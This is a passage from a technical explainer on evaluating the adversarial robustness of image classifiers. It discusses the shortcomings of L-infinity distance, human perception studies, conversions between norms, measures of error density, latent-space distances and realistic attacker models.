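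The limits matter more for scores that include large distances, such as the mean or the area under a whole curve. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that CIFAR-10 perturbations of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers and that perturbations of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Counting every distance above about 25/255 as 25/255 would avoid rewarding a network for keeping its label beyond that point.

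## Weaknesses that L-infinity distance does not record

The L-infinity distance of a perturbation does not measure how visible the change is or how many other nearby images the network gets wrong, even when the perturbation does not change the true label. A curve of these distances also leaves out errors caused by rotating the image or putting a sticker on the object in it.

### A large distance that people barely notice

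If an image consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The L-infinity distance between the two images is 1, the largest possible, but a person sees the same stripes. A solid mid-grey image has no stripes, yet its distance from the original is only 0.5.

Shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel produces an L-infinity distance equal to the largest difference between neighbouring pixel values, so a single sharp edge can make the distance large. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that such a shift is subtle to people but large in any Lp norm for most images.

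*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples from earlier work on CIFAR-10, in which a network misclassified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck after the images were slightly rotated and shifted. The L-infinity distance between each original image and its transformed version was at least 0.87, about 28 times the usual threshold of 8/255, so a network could be perfectly robust at that threshold and still make both errors.

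### Perturbations of equal size

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether a small distance guarantees that two images look alike. They ran three online studies, one for each of three norms, with 399 people in total. Each person labelled 25 images from one of three groups: unmodified images, adversarial examples made to fool only an adversarially trained network, or examples made to fool both the network and people.

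For L2 and L-infinity, the two kinds of attack differed in whether they kept the structural similarity index (SSIM) high or low while searching for an error. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand to mislead people. The table gives the share of labels that people got right.

| Norm and size of change | Data | Unmodified | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
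|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two perturbations with the same L-infinity size of 0.1 can therefore affect people very differently, but they count equally in a distance curve. The study does not show how people respond at the usual CIFAR-10 threshold of 8/255, which is less than a third of 0.1. Participants also labelled single images rather than comparing pairs, so an obvious change could still count as harmless if they recognised the object.

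### Other measures of similarity

Later studies also found a poor match between Lp norms and human judgement. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected people's ratings of how closely adversarial images resembled the originals. They concluded that L0, L2 and L-infinity do not correlate with those ratings, and tested fifteen other image-quality measures as possible replacements. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no Lp norm fitted human perception, for any p from 0 to infinity. SSIM, earth mover's distance and distances between a deep network's internal features did not fit either. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used Lp norms in their attacks, and half of those did so because other papers had.

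SSIM has the same faults as the Lp norms. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of 0.36 between the horse and its slightly transformed copy, where 1 means identical. A portrait scored 0.95 against a copy with another person's face swapped in, but only 0.87 against a copy with random noise.

A more successful candidate is LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in the internal activations of a neural network. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2020) showed people images from seven kinds of attack, including L2 and L-infinity perturbations, spatial distortions and colour changes, each at three strengths. LPIPS distances computed with AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, had a correlation of 0.94 with how people perceived the changes. The 2019 behavioural study found a much weaker result for network features, but it used different images and tests, so the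 two studies do not directly contradict each other.

Replacing L-infinity with LPIPS creates a new problem, because LPIPS depends on a network that an adversary can also fool. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations often reverse such a metric's similarity judgement without changing people's opinions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) argues that no single Lp norm can explain every aspect of how people judge similarity. But the L-infinity distance between two given images is exact, and anyone can check it by subtracting one image from the other.

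### Thresholds in different norms

If an adversary changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255, the L2 size of the perturbation is

(8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74

RobustBench uses an L2 threshold of 0.5 for the same images, as Croce and colleagues explain. The L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows some perturbations with an L2 distance more than three times that threshold. To stay within the threshold, an adversary could change only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255. But the adversary could also change a single value by 0.5, or 127 grey levels, which is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

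Robustness at an L-infinity threshold of 8/255 guarantees little about robustness at an L2 threshold of 0.5, and vice versa, because neither set of perturbations contains the other. A network that is robust at the L-infinity threshold is guaranteed to be robust under L2 only up to 8/255, or about 0.03. For images with 3072 values, a network that is robust at the L2 threshold is guaranteed to be robust under L-infinity only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255.

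The conversion from L-infinity to L2 also depends on image size. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by the usual ImageNet threshold of 4/255 gives an L2 size of 6.1. This is 3.5 times the largest L2 size for CIFAR-10, even though the L-infinity threshold is half as large.

Any perturbation with an L-infinity size of 0.1 has an L2 size of at most 5.54 on CIFAR-10, so it also satisfies the L2 limit of 6. Yet in the human studies, people were right on 36% of the misleading L-infinity images and 57% of the misleading L2 images. The two studies used different images and people, but the size of the gap suggests that the L2 search missed images within its limit that would have misled people more often.

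*Adversarial examples and where to find them*, which compares robustness curves, reports that training for L-infinity is surprisingly effective at improving robustness under other Lp norms. This is compatible with the benchmark by Scionis and colleagues, in which the best L-infinity network ranked in the bottom half under every other norm. A network can be much more robust under L2 than an ordinary network and still be less robust than most networks trained for L2.

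### Rotations, lines and patches

Training against L-infinity perturbations helps less reliably against changes that are not small in any Lp norm. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained this way remain vulnerable to small rotations and shifts. It argues that robustness to any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

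Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known MNIST network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded by 2018. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker freely change a digit's background, meaning every pixel more than two steps from any bright pixel. The digits remained readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and repeated this until the network made an error. This took a median of six tries and did not require access to the network's weights.

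Extending the curve to larger ε would not help measure such errors, because the background changes were so large that images of other digits lay within the same L-infinity distance of the original. Robustness to small L-infinity changes did not carry over to background changes, but the result does not show that L-infinity training made the network worse at handling them.

A sticker or patch that covers 7 × 7 pixels of a 32 × 32 image leaves 95% of the image untouched, but it can change the covered pixels by as much as 1, the full range of pixel values. Brightening every pixel by 20 levels out of 255 hardly alters what the image looks like, but it is also well outside the 8/255 limit.

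Croce and colleagues keep separate leaderboards for natural changes such as noise or blur. These leaderboards average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption, rather than letting an attacker choose the worst one. The researchers also cite several studies in which Lp robustness improved robustness to perturbations absent from training. They call robustness to small Lp perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

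### How common errors are around an image

The nearest error to an image may be one of many nearby errors or almost the only one. Suppose an adversary can change each of two pixels by up to 10 levels. One classifier errs whenever the first pixel rises by more than 4 levels, so its adversarial distance is 4, and it errs on 30% of the allowed images. A second classifier errs only when the first pixel rises by 2 to 3 levels and the second changes by less than half a level. Its distance is 2, but it errs on only 0.25% of the allowed images. Under random changes, the classifier with the larger distance makes 120 times as many errors.

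In images with many pixels, errors can be close to the original image and still be extremely rare. The linear classifier in the first section had 784 weights of absolute size 1 and a score of 20, which gave it an adversarial distance of about 0.026. Suppose every pixel instead moves up or down by a random amount of up to 0.1, nearly four times that distance. The changes mostly cancel out, so the probability that the label flips is below 10⁻³³.

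Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, propose measuring this probability directly. Let X be a random image within ε of the original, and let s(X) be the highest wrong label's score minus the original label's score. The measure is

I = Pr[s(X) ≥ 0]

Plain sampling estimates I as the share of random images with an error, but this needs far too many samples if errors are rare. Webb and colleagues use adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. The program draws 10,000 random images and keeps the 10% with the highest s. It copies these until it has 10,000 again, then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the lowest value among the images it kept. It then keeps the top 10% of the new images and repeats the process until that lowest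 value reaches zero. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, so if six rounds are followed by one in which 30% of the images are errors, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

One test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and shown that 172 of them could fail. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples found no failure for 8 of these. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes.

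Webb and colleagues also tracked an MNIST network during certified training for perturbations of up to 0.1. The training made errors rarer among random perturbations of up to 0.2, but among those of up to 0.3, errors began to grow more common again after about 20 epochs. This result comes from one network and 50 test images, but it shows that training against small perturbations can make errors more common among larger ones.

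An estimate of zero does not prove safety, because the program stops once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum and so can miss errors in a very small region. An adversary may find that region easily by following the gradient. Webb and colleagues concede that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

### Testing the density of errors

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines "adversarial density" as the share of images within ε that are adversarial. The paper's program, PROVERO, tests whether this density is at most a threshold θ or greater than θ + η, where η is a small tolerance, but does not estimate the density itself. Its answer is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

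A direct approach would estimate the density to within η/2 from N random images and compare the estimate with the threshold. Chernoff bounds, which limit how far a sample average is likely to stray from its true mean, give a sufficient number of images:

N = 12 ln(1/δ) / η²

For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this is about 55 million samples. PROVERO reduces the number by running easier tests first. If θ is 0.1, it may test whether the density is below 0.03 or above 0.25 before it tries to distinguish 0.1 from 0.101. If the true density is 0.3, it needs only 4,246 samples. It needs about as many as the direct approach only when the density is very close to the threshold.

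Baluta and colleagues then searched for the largest ε at which PROVERO confirmed a density below 0.001, which they call "adversarial hardness". They compared it with the distances found by PGD for 25 images on each of 38 MNIST and ImageNet networks. The correlation averaged 0.858, ranging from 0.58 for Inception-v3 to 0.98 for a small MNIST network. They suggest using hardness instead of attack distances to compare two networks' robustness.

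The correlations do not support that use, because Baluta and colleagues calculated each one over the images of a single network. For a linear classifier with many weights of similar size, the adversarial distance and the hardness are both proportional to the score, so their correlation across images is nearly perfect. But the distance is the score divided by ‖w‖₁, while the hardness depends on the score divided by ‖w‖₂, so the two measures can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust. The classifier with 784 equal weights and a score of 20 has a distance of 0.026 and a hardness of about 0.40, ignoring the limits on pixel values. One with 100 equal weights and a score of 4 has a larger distance, 0.04, but a smaller hardness, about 0.22.

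For some purposes, the density of errors around an input is a better measure than the distance to the nearest one. In randomized smoothing, one nearby error does not matter if most of the noisy copies of the input receive the correct label. Baluta and colleagues point out that the network with the lower density can give the better smoothed classifier, even if its nearest error is closer.

### Distances between generated images

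Few L-infinity perturbations resemble anything that happens to real images. In *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis measure distance between latent codes, the short lists of numbers that a generative model turns into images. This allows larger, more natural changes, because a small change to the code can alter a feature such as a face's expression, which would take large changes to many pixels.

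They train a separate generative model for each class, assuming that every image a model generates belongs to that model's class. For each test image, they find a code that approximately reproduces it and move this code slightly towards the average to keep the generated images plausible. They then use PGD to search for the smallest L2 change to the code that makes the classifier err.

They tested five classifiers on each of three tasks: recognizing MNIST digits, identifying the gender of faces in CelebA photographs, and telling bedrooms from churches in the LSUN collection. Two of the five were trained on images with visible random noise, which also increased their adversarial distances. The table compares one of these with an ordinary classifier. The ratio in the third column is the noise-trained classifier's mean L-infinity distance divided by the ordinary one's.

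| Task | Clean accuracy, ordinary and noise-trained | Ratio of L-infinity distances | Mean latent distance, ordinary and noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 97.5% and 96.8% | 3.6 | 0.097 and 0.096 |
| LSUN | 98.0% and 93.5% | 4.9 | 0.106 and 0.098 |

The noise-trained classifiers were several times as robust to changes in pixels but no more robust to changes in the latent code. On CelebA and LSUN, Buzhinsky and colleagues found no association or a negative one between the two kinds of robustness across the five classifiers. Robustness to latent changes tended to rise with clean accuracy. On MNIST, the two kinds of robustness were correlated.

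These results come from small classifiers trained without PGD, so they may not apply to the networks on RobustBench. Latent distances also depend on the quality of the generative model. At the setting used in the table, about half of the smallest CelebA perturbations produced visible artefacts, so some of the errors may be due to faults in the generated images.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the attacks that researchers used to motivate work on small perturbations. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers must make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

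Most attackers have more freedom than a limit on L-infinity distance allows. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will accept a visible change. A spammer can design an image from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle.

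An attacker can also submit unmodified images until the network gets one wrong. Training that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. The network that leads RobustBench on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.3% of clean images, so this attack needs about 16 images on average. Against the ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which misclassifies 5.2%, it needs about 19.

Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others about how to weigh such errors. He argues that the choice between clean and robust accuracy should depend on how often the network will face an adversary, and that it matters whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it. The fast gradient sign method tries a single point near each image, and for an undefended network that point is very often an error. A measure of error density would miss this weakness because a single point has no volume.

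Of the two RobustBench networks, the robust one is 1.1 percentage points less accurate on clean inputs but 73.7 points more accurate under attack at 8/255. It therefore makes fewer errors overall if attackers perturb more than about 1.5% of inputs within this limit. In an example that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, this break-even share was 7.1% for another defence. Neither figure applies if attackers make larger changes.

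Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues accept that Lp limits do not match real threats well, but defend them because a precise limit makes a claim of robustness possible to refute. No experiment can disprove the claim that a network is secure against small changes if "small" is left undefined. They also value worst-case tests where there is no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search may find it.

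Carlini and colleagues add that a network without Lp robustness will almost certainly lack robustness to more realistic attacks. This follows if the real attacker can make every small change available to the Lp attacker, as someone uploading an image file can. It is less certain if the attacker can only put a sticker on a road sign, because they cannot control the other pixels the camera records.
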